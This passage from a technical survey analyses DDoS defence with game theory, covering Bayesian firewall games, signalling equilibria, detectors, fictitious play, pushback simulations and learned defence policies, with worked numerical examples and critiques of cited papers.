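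Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds form. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often bots behave in the observed way divided by how often users do. At p = 0.8, the prior odds that a sender is a bot are 4. All users send slowly but only 5/12 of bots do, so the likelihood ratio for a slow sender is 5/12 and the posterior odds are 5/3. The bots attack just often enough to bring the odds to this value, at which the defender is indifferent between its actions.

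Once p is above the cut-off, changes in the payoffs have odd effects. Suppose that p = 0.8 and the defender comes to care more about users, so its loss from blocking one rises from 5 to 10. The firewall still passes one slow flow in three, because that figure depends only on the bots' payoffs, but the share of bots that attack rises from 42% to 83%.

Raising the cost of an attack from 1 to 2 also leaves the defender's average loss unchanged at 1. The firewall passes two slow flows in three instead of one in three, so fewer users lose their connection but more attacks get through. The cost would have to exceed 3 to deter the bots.

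A defender who could commit to a policy in advance would do better. It could commit to passing slightly less than a third of slow flows, which would deter every bot and limit its loss to about 0.67. But as with the random thresholds, the defender would want to abandon the policy once the bots had gone.

The defender also needs a reasonable estimate of p. If p is 0.8 but the defender believes it is 0.5, the firewall passes everything, all the bots attack once they notice, and the loss is 2.4 instead of 1. If p is 0.5 but the defender believes it is 0.8, the loss is between 1.67 and 2.17, depending on how many bots attack, compared with 1.5 under the correct policy.

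### Pooling, separating and the cases in between

*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, 2017) describes models of this kind as signalling games. A sender with a private type acts, and a receiver who sees the action but not the type responds. Game theorists call the sender's action a message, even if it isn't meant to communicate anything. Here the message is the speed of the flow.

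The equilibrium below p = 0.625 is a pooling equilibrium, in which bots and users send the same message, so the defender learns nothing from it and keeps the prior belief. In a separating equilibrium, the two types send different messages and the defender learns each sender's type. The equilibrium at p = 0.8 is partially separating. Seeing a slow flow lowers the defender's estimate that the sender is a bot from 80% to 62.5%, because most bots have stayed quiet, but the defender still can't be certain. *Deception by Design* (2015) relates pooling to deceptive behaviour, separating to truthful behaviour, and partial separation to partly truthful behaviour.

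The hand-solved game has no separating equilibrium. If bots never sent slowly, every slow flow would come from a user and the firewall would pass it, so a bot could get a payoff of 2 by sending slowly. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) reports the same result for a different game, in which the sender wants to deceive and the receiver wants to guess the type. For some parameter values, that game has no pooling equilibrium either, which again leaves only partially separating equilibria. The firewall game could have a separating equilibrium only if a bot lost more than it gained by imitating a user.

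A Bayesian game doesn't have to be a signalling game. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which players know their own types and act without seeing what anyone else does. The hand-solved game also fits this definition, since the defender can decide in advance how to treat a slow flow. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (2018) includes a theorem that such a game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium whenever the number of types is finite. There may well be no other kind of equilibrium, as in the hand-solved game at p = 0.8.

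Aydeger and colleagues look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires the defender to hold a belief about the sender after any possible message. Bayes' rule supplies that belief only for messages that some type sends in equilibrium, so signalling games leave open what the defender should believe after any other message. The hand-solved game avoids this problem by assumption.

Suppose p is 0.3 and users can also send fast, which they slightly prefer. A fast attack does the same harm as a slow one, and the defender chooses whether the firewall blocks fast flows. In one equilibrium, the defender believes that only bots send fast and blocks fast flows, so everyone sends slowly and nothing contradicts the belief. In another, everyone sends fast and the firewall passes the flows. Users are better off in the second equilibrium, and the defender is no worse off. A defender who has always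 blocked fast flows as suspicious may therefore be relying on an untested belief, because the blocking deters everyone from sending fast.

### Adding a detector

Real defenders usually have some evidence besides speed, such as the order in which a sender requests pages. Suppose a detector flags 70% of the bots that attack slowly and 10% of users, and p is still 0.8.

If the firewall blocked every flagged flow and passed the rest, an attack would get through 30% of the time and earn 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 on average. No bot would attack, and the firewall would then have no reason to block anyone. So in equilibrium both sides again randomize. The firewall passes every unflagged flow and, on average, one flagged flow in 21. About 6% of bots attack, compared with 42% without the detector, and the defender's average loss falls from 1 to 0.14.

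A detector that flags 60% of bots, with the same false-alarm rate, leaves the average loss unchanged at 1. An attack now earns 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 even if the firewall blocks every flagged flow, so bots still have a reason to attack. In equilibrium, 94% of them do, and the firewall blocks all flagged flows and one in six unflagged flows. Users benefit because the firewall blocks 25% of them instead of 67%, but more than twice as many attacks get through.

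The detector mostly changes who suffers until its catch rate reaches two thirds, where an attack just breaks even. Above that rate, it deters attacks. The change is sharp because the model assumes that all bots have the same costs and know how good the detector is. If some bots were cheaper to run than others, the improvement would be more gradual.

### On a link, the harm depends on the total

In the hand-solved game, every attack that gets through lowers the defender's payoff by 3, however many others there are. On a bottleneck link, a single bot may do no harm, and the harm from each additional bot depends on how full the link already is, which changes the blocking rule more than one might expect.

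On an overloaded link, users receive D = B·U/T, as before. If A is the attack traffic that reaches the link, so that T = U + A, differentiating gives the cost of each kind of mistake, per Mbps:

- blocking user traffic reduces D by B·A/T²,
- passing attack traffic reduces D by B·U/T².

The ratio of the two costs is A/U. If each bot sends at the same rate as each user, the odds that a flow comes from a bot are the number of bots divided by the number of users, which is also A/U. The two sides of the blocking rule are then equal whatever the size of the botnet, so the defender gains nothing by blocking flows at random. In the running example of 20 users and an attack of 5,000 Mbps in flows of 60 Mbps each, the posterior odds are more than 4 to 1, so a defender who applied the 5/3 rule from the hand-solved game would block every flow and cut the users' delivered traffic from 387 Mbps to zero.

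Even a weak clue is enough to justify blocking, though, as long as the link stays full. If bots show some feature more often than users do, the odds that a flow with that feature comes from a bot exceed A/U, so the defender should block those flows. The detector that flags 70% of bots and 10% of users would raise delivered user traffic from 387 to 837 Mbps. A poor one that flags 20% of bots and 10% of users would still raise it to 425 Mbps. These figures assume that the bots don't change their behaviour, so they leave out any deterrent effect.

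The rule no longer depends on the prior probability. A defender of an overloaded link can block the most suspicious flows first and stop when the remaining flows fit within the link's capacity, as in the repaired firewall game but ranking flows by suspicion instead of speed. A fixed penalty for each undetected bot makes more sense for a server on which every malicious request does separate damage.

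### Zhang, Jiang and Wu's version of the firewall game

Zhang and colleagues added sender types to the firewall game of Wu and colleagues. They mainly wanted a uniform way to model several kinds of security game. They wrote the models in a probabilistic extension of the Calculus of Communicating Systems, a process calculus (a notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages).

In the game Zhang and colleagues define, each round begins with Nature choosing the sender's type, Zombie or Regular. They call the sender "the user", even when it is a zombie. The user sends a request to the network, which forwards it to the defender without revealing the user's type. The defender answers with an instruction, such as a firewall midpoint, and the network informs the user. The network then logs the two actions, records the payoffs and moves to its next state, possibly at random.

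Writing every message out this way produces a large graph of states. The algorithm for finding an equilibrium has four steps:

1. Merge states that are interchangeable, meaning that the same things can happen next with the same probabilities and payoffs.
2. Collapse each chain of messages into one arrow from state to state, labelled with the type, the two actions, the probabilities and the payoffs.
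3. Replace the defender's payoff on each arrow with an average over the types, weighted by how likely each type is, given the request.
4. Solve the graph backwards, starting with the groups of states that the game can never leave. Where states form a loop, recalculate the payoffs until they stop changing, with later rounds counting for less.

The third step is where the incomplete information comes in. If q(t) is the prior probability of type t, and P(u | t) is the probability that this type makes request u, the defender's belief after seeing u is

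P(t | u) = P(u | t)·q(t) / Σ P(u | t′)·q(t′),

where the sum runs over all types t′. This is Bayes' rule, but the order of the steps creates a problem. The algorithm needs P(u | t) in step 3 and works out what each type does only in step 4. In a Bayesian equilibrium these have to agree, because the defender's beliefs should follow from what the types actually do.

In the hand-solved game at p = 0.8, assuming that every bot attacks leads to a contradiction. Step 3 gives an 80% chance that a slow flow is an attack, so the defender's best reply is to block, but by step 4, bots should then stay quiet. Starting from the correct figure of 5/12 wouldn't help, because Zhang and colleagues define a strategy as exactly one pair of actions for each type in each state, which rules out a strategy in which five bots in twelve attack.

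The proof that the calculation converges relies on another awkward assumption, that whatever is better for the user is worse for the defender. This is reasonable for an attacker, but Zhang and colleagues extend it to regular users on the grounds that more requests give the defender more load-balancing work. This makes regular users opponents of the firewall that is supposed to protect them, and it may be why the calculation for the regular user has no sensible optimum between the extremes.

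Earlier in 2015, Zhang and colleagues had published a complete-information version with one attacker, one defender and no types. They tested it on an older example of an attack on a local network, for which other researchers had found three equilibria. Their method kept two and rejected the third as invalid. The method works better without types because the game then has no beliefs that could be wrong, but it still finds only unrandomised strategies.

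### Does the zombie ever pass for a user?

In the DDoS example, the two types are equally likely, and the defender answers the regular user's eight flows with a midpoint of 228.8 and the zombie's 20 flows with 322. Total traffic is fixed at 800 Mbps for the regular user and 5,000 Mbps for the zombie. Each type chooses only how many flows to divide its total among, so no choice by the zombie looks like any choice by the user. To match the user's 100 Mbps per flow, the zombie would need 50 bots, and the defender would see 50 flows instead of eight. Bayes' rule therefore assigns probability one to the true type after any request, whether the prior chance of a zombie is 1% or 99%, so the equal priors have no effect on the reported results.

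*Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* also has an attacker and a legitimate user, but both can take the same actions, such as asking for higher access privileges on a system. What the defender can infer from such a request depends on how often each type makes it. A Bayesian game needs this kind of overlap for the defender's beliefs to affect its decisions.

The two midpoints also favour the zombie over the regular user. By the printed formulas, the zombie's payoff, after a cost of 10 for each bot, is about 1,920 at its own midpoint and only 1,566 at the regular user's, so it would have no reason to pass for a regular user even if it could. A regular user would want to pass for a zombie, because the firewall would then let through 90% of each flow instead of 78%.

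The zombie's choice of 20 bots is also not a best reply to the midpoint of 322, because dividing the same 5,000 Mbps among 27 bots would give it a higher payoff, about 1,972.

In a version with real uncertainty, the defender sets one midpoint before any traffic arrives, knowing only that the newcomer is equally likely to be either type. The next table uses Zhang and colleagues' traffic figures to show how much legitimate traffic reaches the server.

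| Midpoint (Mbps) | Delivered if the newcomer is a regular user | Delivered if it is a zombie | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 133 | 1,277 | 811 | 1,044 |
| 228.8 | 1,640 | 623 | 1,132 |
| 322 | 1,840 | 499 | 1,170 |
| Firewall off | 2,000 | 387 | 1,194 |

If these senders are as likely to attack as not, the defender should switch the firewall off. Filtering becomes the better choice only when the probability of an attack exceeds about 57%, so the decision now depends heavily on the prior.

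Even this isn't an equilibrium, because with the firewall off, the zombie could do the same damage by sending all 5,000 Mbps from one machine and save the cost of the other 19. A midpoint of 1,000 would then remove almost the whole attack and hardly affect anyone else, so the defender would switch the firewall back on. As with the hard threshold, the two sides would keep changing strategy in response to each other, and a full solution would probably need randomisation.

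### Where the two types came from

Games about a sender who may be malicious are older than the firewall games and come from intrusion detection in mobile ad hoc networks, where devices such as phones or radios relay one another's traffic without fixed equipment. Patcha and Park (2004), in *A game theoretic approach to modeling intrusion detection*, point out that these networks have no central authority to verify identities. They model a two-player game between a device and a potential attacker. The defender does not know whether the other device is regular or malicious, and starts with a probability for each.

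Liu, Comaniciu and Man (a different Liu from the one who modelled pushback) published a related game in 2006, which Manshaei and colleagues class as a dynamic Bayesian game in their survey. Its practical result is a hybrid monitoring system. A light monitor runs all the time and estimates what a neighbouring device is doing, and a heavier one, which drains the battery faster, is kept as a last resort.

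In their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues describe signalling games as a common tool for intrusion detection in ad hoc networks, used to analyse equilibria qualitatively. Their later model has the same two kinds of sender and adds numbers. Unlike the zombie in the DDoS example, a malicious device in the intrusion games can behave normally for as long as that suits it, which is why the defender's belief is useful.

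Mistakes also do different harm in the two settings. Monitoring a harmless neighbour uses some battery power but lets its traffic through, whereas blocking a harmless customer denies that customer service. Suppose that monitoring any device lowers the defender's payoff by 0.5 and always stops an attack that would lower it by 3. The defender should then monitor when the chance of an attack exceeds one sixth, compared with 62.5% for blocking in the hand-solved game. A flood defender who used a threshold from the intrusion literature would block far too many people.

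*Proactive Defense Against Physical Denial of Service Attacks using Poisson Signaling Games* (2017) also uses sender types, but applies them to botnet recruitment, which it explicitly contrasts with the work of Wu and colleagues on the flood itself. In its model, a legal minimum standard of device security has only a limited effect on botnet activity, while paying owners to defend their devices actively could in principle reduce it to any level. In the hand-solved game, reducing botnet activity would lower p, and if p fell below 0.625, the firewall could stop turning users away.

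## Learning about senders over repeated rounds

In the one-round Bayesian game, each sender acts once and the defender judges it once. A real flood lasts long enough for the defender to watch a sender over hundreds of packets, and for the attacker to learn how the firewall reacts and change the attack. Wu and colleagues sketch a dynamic version of their firewall game but do not solve it.

Information carries over from one round to the next, and the attacker can sometimes make better use of it than the defender. If nothing carried over, playing a one-round equilibrium in every round would still be an equilibrium.

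### When reacting makes things worse

This example uses the link from the earlier sections, where 20 users send 1,200 Mbps in total and the attack totals 5,000 Mbps. The attacker can change the number of bots between rounds, and the defender always sets the firewall's midpoint to the value that would have been best against the previous round's attack. The table gives users' delivered traffic in Mbps, calculated from Wu and colleagues' formulas.

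| Attack in this round | Firewall set for 10 bots (M = 344) | Firewall set for 31 bots (M = 65) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bots at 500 Mbps each | 1,134 | 616 |
| 31 bots at 161 Mbps each | 417 | 616 |

An attacker who alternates between 10 and 31 bots always faces the wrong firewall setting. Users then receive 516 Mbps on average, compared with 616 Mbps if the attacker used 31 bots in every round. Alternating is also cheaper if the attacker rents bots by the round. If renting one bot for a round costs the attacker the equivalent of 12 Mbps of lost user traffic, alternating raises the attacker's average payoff from 212 to 438.

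The defender would do better here by ignoring the last round and leaving the midpoint at 344. Users would then average 775 Mbps against the same alternating attack. But an attacker who noticed this would use 31 bots every time and cut that to 417 Mbps. Thakoor, Vayanos and colleagues warn in *Game Theory for Strategic DDoS Mitigation* that an intelligent attacker can keep adapting the attack in ways a static defence cannot handle.

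In this example, a firewall that readjusts within a second leaves the attacker almost nothing to exploit, unless the bots can switch just as fast.

### A game of probing and rerouting

Aydeger and colleagues use a client's past behaviour to decide how to treat it next. Their game concerns the Crossfire attack, which bots prepare by mapping the routes to a target area. They released it as a preprint in 2019 and published the journal version in 2021.

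Each client is a bot or a user, and sends either probing traffic, such as traceroute packets, or ordinary traffic. Users sometimes probe too, for instance to find out why a connection is slow. The defender sees the traffic but not whether the client is a bot or a user, and then either reroutes the network's traffic or leaves it alone. Rerouting makes the attacker's map of the network out of date, but it adds load and can disrupt users.

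As in the one-round game, the defender should reroute when the probability that the client is a bot exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is c/L, where c is the defender's loss from rerouting and L is its loss from leaving a bot with an accurate map. For example, if c is 1 and L is 4, the defender should reroute at any probability above 25%.

A bot's choice turns out to be simpler. By the payoffs in the paper, a bot always does better by probing than by sending ordinary traffic, whatever the defender does. This rules out any equilibrium in which bots hide among ordinary traffic, and leaves two main cases:

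- If users send only ordinary traffic, the equilibrium is separating, and the defender reroutes after any probe as long as c is less than L.
- If users probe as well, the equilibrium is pooling, and the defender reroutes only if the prior probability of a bot is above c/L.

The payoff covers only a single exchange, so bots have no reason to be stealthy, which is odd in a model of a stealthy attack. A real attacker could map the routes slowly over several weeks, or map them from one rented machine and keep the bots quiet until the flood. Neither plan would increase the attacker's payoff in this model.

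The paper also gives a cut-off of 0.667 for the defender's belief, but its payoffs imply 0.938, so the two cut-offs lead to different decisions whenever the defender's belief about a client falls between them. With the parameter values listed for the tests, another condition in the printed algorithm always holds, so the algorithm reroutes regardless of the belief.

Aydeger and colleagues compared three policies on an emulated network: no defence, rerouting at regular intervals, and rerouting according to the game. The game-based policy protected the network about as well as extensive rerouting, with much less overhead. If the test code followed the printed algorithm, the lower overhead must have come from the timing of the rerouting and not from the defender's beliefs about individual clients.

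### A weighted sum instead of Bayes' rule

After each packet, the defender updates its belief about the client that sent it. Aydeger and colleagues use a weighted sum of the old belief, the average for the network and the latest packet. With weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, this gives

new belief = 0.9 × old belief + 0.09 × network average + 0.01 × latest packet,

where the calculations below count a probing packet as 1 and an ordinary packet as 0.

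Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the client is a bot by the packet's likelihood ratio. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) applies the rule to a game with many rounds in which an attacker tries to work out which asset is real. Each type's behaviour in the game can depend on everything that has happened so far.

To compare the two methods, suppose that 50% of a bot's packets are probes, against 5% of a user's. These rates are invented. The defender's belief starts at 20%, and the network average stays at 20%.

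| Packet received | Belief by weighted sum | Belief by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 20% |
| Probe | 20.8% | 71.4% |
| Probe | 21.5% | 96.2% |
| Probe | 22.2% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary | 21.8% | 99.2% |

Three probes in a row would be very unusual for a user, but they barely change the weighted sum. More packets don't solve this, because in the long run the belief is 0.9 times the network average plus 0.1 times the client's own share of probes, so the beliefs about any two clients end up at most ten percentage points apart. If the network average stays at 20%, the belief settles at 28% for a client that sends only probes and at 18% for one that never probes.

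A defender who rerouted only when a belief passed 0.667 would therefore never react to a single persistent prober on a quiet network. Even for a client that only probes, the network average would have to reach 63% before the defender rerouted.

Removing the network average would help, but not enough. With weights of 99% on the old belief and 1% on the latest packet, the belief settles near the client's own share of probes, which is 50% for a bot and 5% for a user. This separates the two groups, although the belief takes about 70 packets to move halfway to that share. But the belief still measures a share of packets, not the probability that the client is a bot. In this example, a client that probes half the time is almost certainly a bot, yet the belief about it would settle near 50%. It therefore makes little sense to compare the belief with a cut-off derived from payoffs.

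One advantage of the weighted sum is that the defender doesn't need to know how often bots and users probe. Another is that the network average raises suspicion of everyone when probing increases across the network, which helps if an attacker spreads the mapping over thousands of bots that send one probe each. A Bayesian defender can get the second benefit too by treating the proportion of bots as unknown and estimating it from all the clients together.

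### Bots that behave well first

A bot can also try to earn the defender's trust. Suppose it sends 20 ordinary packets before its first probe. A defender who applies Bayes' rule with the rates above, and assumes that every bot probes half the time from the beginning, will lower its belief that the sender is a bot from 20% to less than one in a million. That belief then passes 50% only on the bot's seventh probe.

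The fault is in the defender's model of how bots behave, not in Bayes' rule. If the defender knew that half of all bots wait for 20 packets before they start probing, its belief that the sender is a bot would be 26% after 20 ordinary packets. This is slightly higher than at the start, because about two users in three would have sent at least one probe by then. A single probe would then raise the belief to 78%.

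The attacker can respond by making the bots wait longer or for a random time, or by adding a few harmless probes. The defender then needs a new estimate of the bots' behaviour. As in the one-round game, beliefs and strategies must be consistent with each other, but the strategies now cover everything a sender might do over its whole history.

Waiting also hurts the attacker, because a bot does no harm while it behaves well, and the machine's owner may find and remove the infection in the meantime. Even an imperfect belief system can delay an attack if the defender limits new senders' access until they have built up a history.

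### Fictitious play

Bayes' rule needs a prior and a theory of how each type behaves. In fictitious play, a much simpler method from 1951, each side records how often the other has used each of its options. It then chooses the best reply to those frequencies, as if the other side were picking at random with those probabilities. Khirwadkar uses this method because a player needs to know only its own payoffs and the other side's past moves.

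The record is easy to update. After τ rounds, the new frequencies are

p(τ + 1) = (τ/(τ + 1)) · p(τ) + (1/(τ + 1)) · v(τ),

where v(τ) is 1 for the option that the opponent has just used and 0 for the others. Unlike the 1% in Aydeger and colleagues' formula, the weight on the latest observation shrinks as the record grows.

This is one way an attacker could arrive at the odds in the four-cell game, where the attacker attacks one time in five and the defender filters four times in five. Suppose the attacker attacks in the first round and the filter is off. The defender has seen only attacks, so it switches the filter on. The attacker keeps attacking until the filter has been on in four rounds out of five, then stops. If the attacker breaks ties by staying quiet and the defender breaks them by filtering, the attacker attacks in rounds 1 to 5, stays quiet in rounds 6 to 32, and starts again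 in round 33.

Over a very long time, the frequencies do approach one in five and four in five. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that such convergence occurs in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. Khirwadkar notes that it also occurs in other games if one side has only two options, but can fail when each side has three.

The long runs are a weakness, though, because anyone who knows that the defender is using fictitious play can calculate its next move exactly. A true mixed strategy avoids this because it is unpredictable in every round.

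Fictitious play also reacts slowly after a long history. In the firewall example, a defender who had faced 100 rounds of the 10-bot attack would keep the midpoint at 344 for more than 200 rounds after the attacker switched to 31 bots. The attacker wouldn't gain much overall, because the first 100 rounds did little damage. But an extortionist who cared only about the day of a big sale could lead the defender to expect the wrong attack, then switch on that day. Giving more weight to recent rounds reduces this danger but brings back some of the overreaction in the alternating example.

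### Frequencies without labels

A defender who can't label senders can count how many packets were probes but not how many of the bots' packets were, so it has trouble keeping a record of how bots behave. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) addresses this problem for an attacker who can't tell real machines from decoys. The attacker sees only the overall frequency of each signal, but in the model it also knows how the real machines behave, so it can work out the decoys' behaviour from the remainder.

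The same calculation works for bots and users. If a share p of clients are bots, users probe with frequency u, and probes make up a share P of all packets, then bots must probe with frequency

u + (P − u)/p,

assuming that everyone sends the same number of packets. With 20% bots, users who probe 5% of the time and an overall share of 14%, the bots' frequency is 50%.

The estimate is fragile because the formula divides by p. If only 10% of clients were bots, the same traffic would mean that bots probe 95% of the time. The estimate also relies on the law of large numbers, so the frequencies must stay stable long enough to measure, and an attacker has a good reason to change them. Still, a defender can use the method to learn how bots behave as a group without identifying any of them, if it has a good record of normal traffic from before the attack.

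### The Illinois pushback study

Khirwadkar tested fictitious play against flooding in work with Kien Nguyen, David Nicol and Tamer Başar at the University of Illinois, first published in 2010. The defence is pushback, the cooperative rate-limiting in Liu's game. Attackers can fake source addresses, so the routers identify suspicious traffic only by its destination and treat a user who visits the attacked server the same as a bot that floods it.

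The simulated network has two servers and 64 hosts, of which eight are bots and 56 are users. The attacker chooses among five sending rates. The defender chooses among six settings, which differ in how often routers check for congestion, how long they keep a limit in place, and how much packet loss they accept. The payoffs combine users' bandwidth and the attacker's share of the link in the same 4-to-1 proportion as Liu's.

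Khirwadkar and colleagues used a network simulator called PRIME. They first ran the players through all 30 combinations of attack rate and defence setting and measured the payoffs. Then they let the two sides play for about 300 rounds of 50 seconds each, a little over four hours of network time.

On the smaller network, with a 2 Mbps link, play settled on the Nash equilibrium that a standard solver had found. In that equilibrium, the attacker sent 27.5 Mbps, and the defender checked for congestion every two seconds and accepted 3% loss. In the measurements for that defence setting, the method could do little for some users.

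| Total attack sent (Mbps) | Attack traffic that got through (kbps) | Users' traffic to the attacked destination (kbps) | Other users' traffic (kbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.275 | 219 | 780 | 864 |
| 2.75 | 235 | 146 | 982 |
| 27.5 | 241 | 16.5 | 524 |
| 91.7 | 240 | 15.5 | 533 |

Pushback kept the attack traffic at about 240 kbps however fast the bots sent, but users still had to compete with a much faster flood within the limited traffic. At equilibrium, users of the attacked destination got 98% less traffic through than under the weakest attack, and users as a whole received about 28% of the bandwidth they wanted. A filter that can't separate users from bots can protect the neighbours of an attacked server, but the attacker still controls almost all the traffic to that server.

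In this example, the defender's choice of setting made little difference, so even a very good learning method could not have helped much. Against the equilibrium attack, the best of the six settings scored 0.4005 and the worst 0.3841, while reducing the attack to 2.75 Mbps would have raised the score to about 0.64.

The second network used faster connections and a 155.52 Mbps link, and the players' choices again matched the calculated equilibrium. The attacker sent 275 Mbps, although it could have sent up to 13.8 Gbps. The evidence that this was the best choice is weak, because sending more makes almost no difference once an attack has filled the link. In a simulation with random background traffic, 275 Mbps beat the three stronger attacks by only 0.0001 to 0.0002 points.

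The attacker's payoffs listed for this network are all 0.2 higher than the printed formula gives. This doesn't affect the equilibrium, since adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the best replies unchanged. The result for the weakest attack is more puzzling. Bots and users together send 155 Mbps, just under the link's capacity, yet only 34.6 of the users' 124 Mbps gets through.

In both networks, the two sides' payoffs add up to the same number for every combination of strategies. The game is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game, and Robinson's theorem guarantees that fictitious play converges. The simulations confirm this, but they don't test the harder case in which the sum of the payoffs varies.

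Khirwadkar's thesis also includes another game, with four kinds of attack and a matching defence for each. The attacker can flood a server with connection requests, flood it with replies to false requests, guess passwords or scan for open ports. After 105 rounds of three minutes each, the defender's average payoff was −0.986, below the equilibrium payoff of −0.940. Khirwadkar attributes the gap to the time needed to learn. Against an attacker who always flooded with connection requests, the defender quickly learned the right defence and its payoff rose to −0.5.

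In this game, the defender can easily see the attacker's moves because each attack leaves a distinct trace in the logs. To see the defender's moves, the attacker has to launch weak versions of all four attacks and check which ports the server then blocks. In a flood from unlabelled senders, the defender has the harder task, because it may not know how much of the traffic is an attack, while an attacker can test what gets through. The simulator measured the payoffs with the bots already identified, but a real defender would have to estimate those payoffs.

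### Policies that learn from experience

Recent systems replace payoff tables with machine learning, but most still need labelled data. In *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026), a classifier trained on labelled normal and attack traffic estimates the probability that each flow is malicious. The defence discards flows whose probability exceeds an adjustable threshold. Periodic retraining lets the classifier adapt as attacks change, provided that someone can label the new traffic.

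In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from rewards, so it does not need a correct answer for every flow. The survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) describes a system that gives each flow a risk score and then limits the flow, redirects it or makes the sender solve a puzzle. Another system adjusts rate limits during an attack and earns rewards for blocking malicious requests and keeping service fast for everyone else. To calculate such a reward during training, the designer has to know which requests were malicious.

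Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) train an attacker and a defender together in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*. The attack is a long series of break-in attempts rather than a flood, but the defender has a similar problem identifying the attacker. It sees traffic counts and signs of suspicious activity from a pool of addresses, most of which belong to normal users. Between 50 and 70 normal requests arrive for each action, and the attacker can change address.

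The defender earns 100 points for stopping an attack, loses 8 for limiting an address, and loses another 8 for blocking a normal request. On a simple reading of these rewards, it should limit any address with more than about a 15% chance of being the attacker's, compared with 62.5% in the hand-solved game. The cut-off would be higher if one limit blocked many requests from a real user.

In their experiments, the defender's average reward settled at about 30 to 40 points and rose to between 300 and 600 when both sides could use more complex strategies. The attacker rarely did well, which may be partly due to the reward scheme. A break-in needs at least 300 requests from one address, and the attacker loses 0.25 points per attempt. If that penalty applies to every request, a successful attack worth 100 points leaves a net gain of at most 25. Changing address takes away 8 points and resets the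 request count, whereas a flooding bot loses no such progress when it changes address.

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) brings the learned policy closer to a working system. The platform builds a virtual copy of a computer network, runs attacks on it and uses the measurements to make a faster simulation. A defender learns a policy in the simulation, and Hammar then tests that policy on the virtual copy. An action that takes minutes on the copy takes milliseconds in the simulation, so the defender can practise many thousands of times.

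In one of the platform's four tasks, the defender watches security alerts at a public gateway and decides when to block traffic, without being able to see whether an intruder has got in. One version is a game against an attacker who adapts, and both sides learn by a form of fictitious play. A simple alternative is to calculate the probability of a break-in from the alerts and block traffic when that probability exceeds 75%.

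Across the tasks, the learned policies clearly outperformed such fixed rules, and did almost as well on the virtual copy as in the simulation. The 75% rule is a fairly weak baseline, since the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Hammar also hasn't tried the policies on a live network, and intrusion alerts provide different information from the traffic in a flood.

Hammar proves a loose limit on how much performance can suffer if the simulation is inaccurate. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 9,900 times the error in the simulation's probabilities, multiplied by the largest possible reward in one step. An error of 0.01 could in principle wipe out almost all of a policy's value. In practice, the policy for blocking traffic performed only slightly worse when Hammar deliberately gave the simulation the wrong probability of a successful break-in.

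A defender can learn without labels if it can measure the total damage. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender that divides protection among several targets. The number of attackers, their types and how many targets each one attacks can all change from round to round. After each round, the defender learns only the combined result.

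They measure performance by regret, the difference between what the defender earned and what the best single strategy would have earned over the same rounds. Their method keeps expected regret proportional to √T over T rounds, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Average regret per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The method works because each candidate strategy's payoff is a combination of the payoffs of a few basic strategies. By trying the basic strategies from time to time, the defender can estimate how every other strategy would have done, without working out which senders attacked.

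A firewall could learn its midpoint in a similar way, by choosing from a short list of settings and judging each by something the operator can measure without labelling senders, such as completed orders per minute. Against the attacker who alternated between 10 and 31 bots regardless of the firewall's setting, a low-regret method would gradually approach the 775 Mbps that users get from the best fixed setting, instead of the 516 Mbps they get when the firewall is adjusted to the last attack.

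Applying the theorem itself would take more work. Chen and colleagues assume that the two sides know each other's payoffs, an assumption Khirwadkar wanted to avoid, and that attackers see the defender's randomised strategy before choosing their targets. Time may be an even bigger obstacle, because with 50-second rounds, as in the Illinois study, a ten-minute flood would give the defender only 12 chances to learn.

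## When the attacker's budget or the defender's system is also unknown

A ten-minute flood leaves little time for learning, so both sides start with guesses. Besides not knowing which senders are bots, the defender may not know what the attacker wants or how many bots it can afford. The attacker may not know how much capacity the defender has bought, or whether the server it plans to flood is real.

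### Predicting an attack from the attacker's aims

The pushback game that supplied the earlier payoff weights is a case study in *Incentive-Based Modeling and Inference of Attacker Intent, Objectives, and Strategies* (Liu, Zang and Yu, 2005), which tries to predict attacks from attackers' motives. The paper treats each motive, whether money, fame or terror, as an incentive that the attacker maximises after subtracting costs, which can include the risk of arrest. A modeller who has written down this payoff can use the game's equilibria to see which attacks to expect.

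The method also works in reverse. The defender lists some possible aims, works out how an attacker with each aim would behave, and compares a real attack with those predictions. One attack may match several aims. On a full link in the firewall model, an attacker who wants to occupy bandwidth and one who wants to hurt users would rank floods the same way, because every megabit that users lose goes to attack traffic. The two aims differ only when the link has spare capacity. Filling the example link's free 800 Mbps would earn the attacker 0.08 under Liu and colleagues' weights, although users would lose nothing.

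In the case study, bots and users send ordinary web requests through a network of 64 hosts. Pushback limits traffic by destination, so Liu and colleagues divide traffic into three kinds. Bad traffic comes from bots, poor traffic comes from users trying to reach the attacked site, and good traffic goes elsewhere. A router can't distinguish bad traffic from poor traffic, so they give it only a belief θ that a sender is legitimate. They set θ to one half because the simulation has one attacker and one user, each controlling several machines.

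That figure is far too high for the senders a router has to classify. The attacker uses 12 or 32 bots and the user sends to the attacked site from two or four machines, so between 6% and 25% of those senders are legitimate. Only 2% or 3% of the traffic is legitimate, because the attack is 30 to 50 times as large as the user's traffic to the site.

A more accurate belief would make the defender worse at its job, though. The defender's payoff is

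0.8θ · (share of wanted user traffic that gets through) − 0.2(1 − θ) · (share of the link that attack traffic occupies).

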